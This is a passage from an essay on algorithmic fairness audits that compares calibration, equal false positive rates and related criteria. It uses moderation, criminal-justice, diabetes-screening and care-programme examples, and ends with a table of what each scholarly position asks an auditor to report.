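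Beutel and colleagues at Google offer a more practical defence. They accept that calibration is important mathematically but say it doesn't reflect what users experience. If a service acts against one group's acceptable items several times as often as everyone else's, the group's members notice the removals, and calibrated scores do little to reassure them. They also believe that acting more often against some groups can harm the service itself.

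In their own data, the sensitive groups had higher false positive rates than everyone else and, as far as the limited data showed, generally lower false negative rates. A lower effective threshold for those groups would produce that pattern, but so would a larger share of risky items. Users would lose acceptable items at the same rate in either case, but only a lower threshold would mean that the classifier applied a stricter standard to them. The argument from experience is therefore a good reason to publish the rates and reduce errors, but it doesn't establish unequal treatment.

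Error rates can also reveal problems that calibration hides. Corbett-Davies, Goel and three additional co-authors give an example from diabetes screening in the 2023 journal version of their paper. Using survey data on about 15,000 American adults, they estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index and race. If doctors tested everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 81% of Asian Americans.

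Now suppose the model learned from inaccurate records of Asian patients' age and weight. It would be less able to tell these patients apart, so its estimates would move towards the group's average of 11%, and 97% of them would be above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that the scores would still be calibrated. The FPR would rise from 79% to about 97%, and an auditor who tracked it would see that something was wrong. Hellman argues that more accurate predictions would reduce the unfairness that error rates indicate. A developer can improve accuracy without setting different thresholds for different groups.

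Fabian Beigang's *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023) proposes that an auditor match members of the groups on features relevant to the prediction before comparing them. The matched versions of equalized odds and equal precision can both hold even when the groups' overall base rates differ, because matching removes the difference in base rates that made the two criteria conflict.

In the two-group example, an auditor could keep all of group B's borderline and violating posts but only 9,000 of its 49,000 greetings, the same number as group A has. Both groups would then have an FPR of 1.0% and a precision of 75%. This resembles Google's comparison of items with similar human ratings, and it has the same weakness, because the result depends on what the auditor matches on.

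### What it costs to equalise the rates

When groups' risks differ, equal FPRs usually require applying different thresholds to equally risky cases. In the Broward County example, equal FPRs required replacing a single detention threshold of 25% with thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. A court using those thresholds would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk of violent crime and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. The 2023 version of the paper replaces this example with one about diabetes screening.

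With a single risk threshold of 1.5%, doctors would test 79% of Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of white Americans who don't. To test the same share of each group, they would need thresholds of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Equal FPRs would require thresholds close to these, because most people don't have diabetes. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a worthwhile test, while a white patient with a 1.1% risk would have an unnecessary one. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single threshold gives the groups unequal FPRs.

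Equalising error rates can also hurt the group it is meant to help. The same paper examines a programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs and has room for about 1,000 of nearly 50,000 patients. If the hospital enrols the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled have high costs and 205 are Black. If it equalises FNRs between Black and white patients, those numbers fall to 747 and 113. Equalising FPRs would also enrol fewer Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, however, Black patients had lower costs than white patients, and equalising either error rate would enrol more of them. Whether equalising error rates enrols more or fewer Black patients depends on which group has the higher base rate of high costs, regardless of which group is worse off.

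Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that an efficient policy can sometimes have equal FPRs when places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh competing goals, such as academic preparation and diversity in college admissions. Equalized odds is harder to defend on these grounds, because it adds a second constraint that efficient policies almost never satisfy.

This argument applies less clearly to moderation than to the medical examples. An unnecessary test and a missed illness both harm the same patient, so moving the threshold away from its best value leaves patients worse off. In moderation, as Bakalar and colleagues point out, a wrongful removal mainly harms the author and a missed violation mainly harms readers. If a platform raised the threshold for group A to lower that group's FPR, group A's authors would lose fewer harmless posts, but readers would see more abuse. Whether group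 A as a whole gains depends on whom the abuse targets, since the added harm could fall mostly on other members of group A or on group B.

A platform could deliberately choose different thresholds for different groups. Bakalar and colleagues mention courts, which might treat a false positive as more harmful for groups that tend to be punished more harshly later for having been in prison. A platform might reason similarly about people who depend on it for news in their language. But the right thresholds would then depend on the size of the harm, and would equalise the FPRs only by chance.

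### When the rule or the labels are unjust

All the arguments against equal FPRs take the risks as given. A critic can object that a group's high base rate may itself result from injustice. This objection has several versions, with different consequences for an audit.

Past discrimination may have caused a real difference in behaviour. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this is true of reoffending, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately describing an existing difference. Policymakers can try to reduce the difference, but altering the scores wouldn't help them.

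The labels may also be wrong, because courts want to predict crime but their records contain arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that members of racial minorities are much more likely to be arrested for drug offences than white people who commit the same offences, while arrests for violent crime seem less biased. Long argues that if judges read a COMPAS score as the risk of committing a crime, when it really describes the risk of rearrest, the score is miscalibrated for their purpose, even if it predicts rearrest equally well for both races.

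The care programme has a similar problem. Bakalar and colleagues describe research showing that African-American patients tended to have lower costs than white patients with the same health needs. An audit that uses high cost as its label would count a sick African-American patient with low costs as a negative, and enrolling that patient would count as a false positive. Equalising the FPR would not correct this, because the FPR is calculated from the flawed label.

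In content moderation, the rule itself may be unjust. Suppose a platform bans a word that group B uses as a friendly greeting. In a month, members of group B write 1,000 posts containing the word, on top of those in the two-group example, and the classifier removes them all. An auditor could label these posts by the platform's rule or by the judgement of people who consider the word harmless.

| Group B | Labels follow the rule | Labels treat the word as harmless |
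|---|---|---|
| FPR | 100 of 50,000, 0.2% | 1,100 of 51,000, 2.2% |
| FNR | 100 of 1,400, 7% | 100 of 400, 25% |
| Precision | 1,300 of 1,400, 93% | 300 of 1,400, 21% |
| Share of all posts removed | 1,400 of 51,400, 2.7% | 1,400 of 51,400, 2.7% |

The classifier performs very well when measured against the platform's own labels. Calibration and the implied threshold would not reveal the problem either, because the banned posts would score close to 1 and do break the rule. Standardised rates leave these posts out, since they cover only posts that the rule counts as benign. Comparing the share of posts removed from each group could draw attention to the ban, because that share doesn't depend on the labels. But the share also rises when a group posts more real abuse, so someone still has to judge whether the removals were justified.

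Defenders of equal FPRs sometimes present them as a remedy for this kind of injustice. Long agrees that in the COMPAS case equal FPRs support a plausible recommendation, to detain fewer black defendants, but for the wrong reason. The group with the higher recorded base rate happens to be the disadvantaged one in that case, but in other settings it is not. A platform that banned group B's greeting and then equalised FPRs by its own labels would leave the ban in place. It would also have to remove more of group B's other borderline posts to match the rate for group A, which had 1.0% of its benign posts wrongly removed by the original classifier.

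Bakalar and colleagues deal with this by separating the fairness of a policy from the fairness of its implementation. If the error rates and thresholds show nothing wrong but members of a group still object, the next step is to examine the rule itself, and the people responsible for the policy have to respond. Long thinks it is sometimes fairest to abolish a procedure, as may be true of most pretrial detention.

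### What each position asks an auditor to report

| Position | Main figures | Meaning of an unequal FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Bakalar and colleagues | The implied threshold for each group, and the costs assigned to each kind of error | Not evidence of unfair treatment on its own |
| Long and Hedden | Calibration within each group; for Long, also whether thresholds reflect the harm that errors do | Not unfair in itself; for Long, a reason to investigate |
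| Hellman | The ratio of false positives to false negatives | Suggestive, but the ratio is the main warning sign |
| Supporters of standard equalized odds | The FPR and FNR for each group | Unfair |
| Beutel and colleagues | FPRs overall and among items with similar human ratings | A real burden on users, which differences in difficulty may partly explain |
| Beigang | Error rates and precision for matched members of each group | Unfair if it remains after suitable matching |
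| Critics of the rule or labels | Removals per group, and error rates under alternative labels | Uninformative if the labels are unjust |

In the two-group example, the classifier fails only standard equalized odds, because group A's FPR is five times group B's. The error ratios and matched FPRs are equal, and posts with the same features get the same treatment. When the classifier becomes three times as strict with group B's borderline posts, the implied threshold, the error ratio and the matched FPR all show that group B is treated worse, although group A still has the higher raw FPR.

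An auditor can produce most of these figures from one labelled sample, so there is little reason to publish only those that suit a single theory. The wording of the findings matters more. Long recommends reserving "bias" for miscalibrated scores and inappropriate thresholds, since almost every predictive system has unequal FPRs for some pair of groups. In the original two-group example, the auditor could accurately write that the platform wrongly removed a larger share of group A's harmless posts, removed borderline posts from both groups equally often, and removed the same number of harmless posts per member, on average, in each group.
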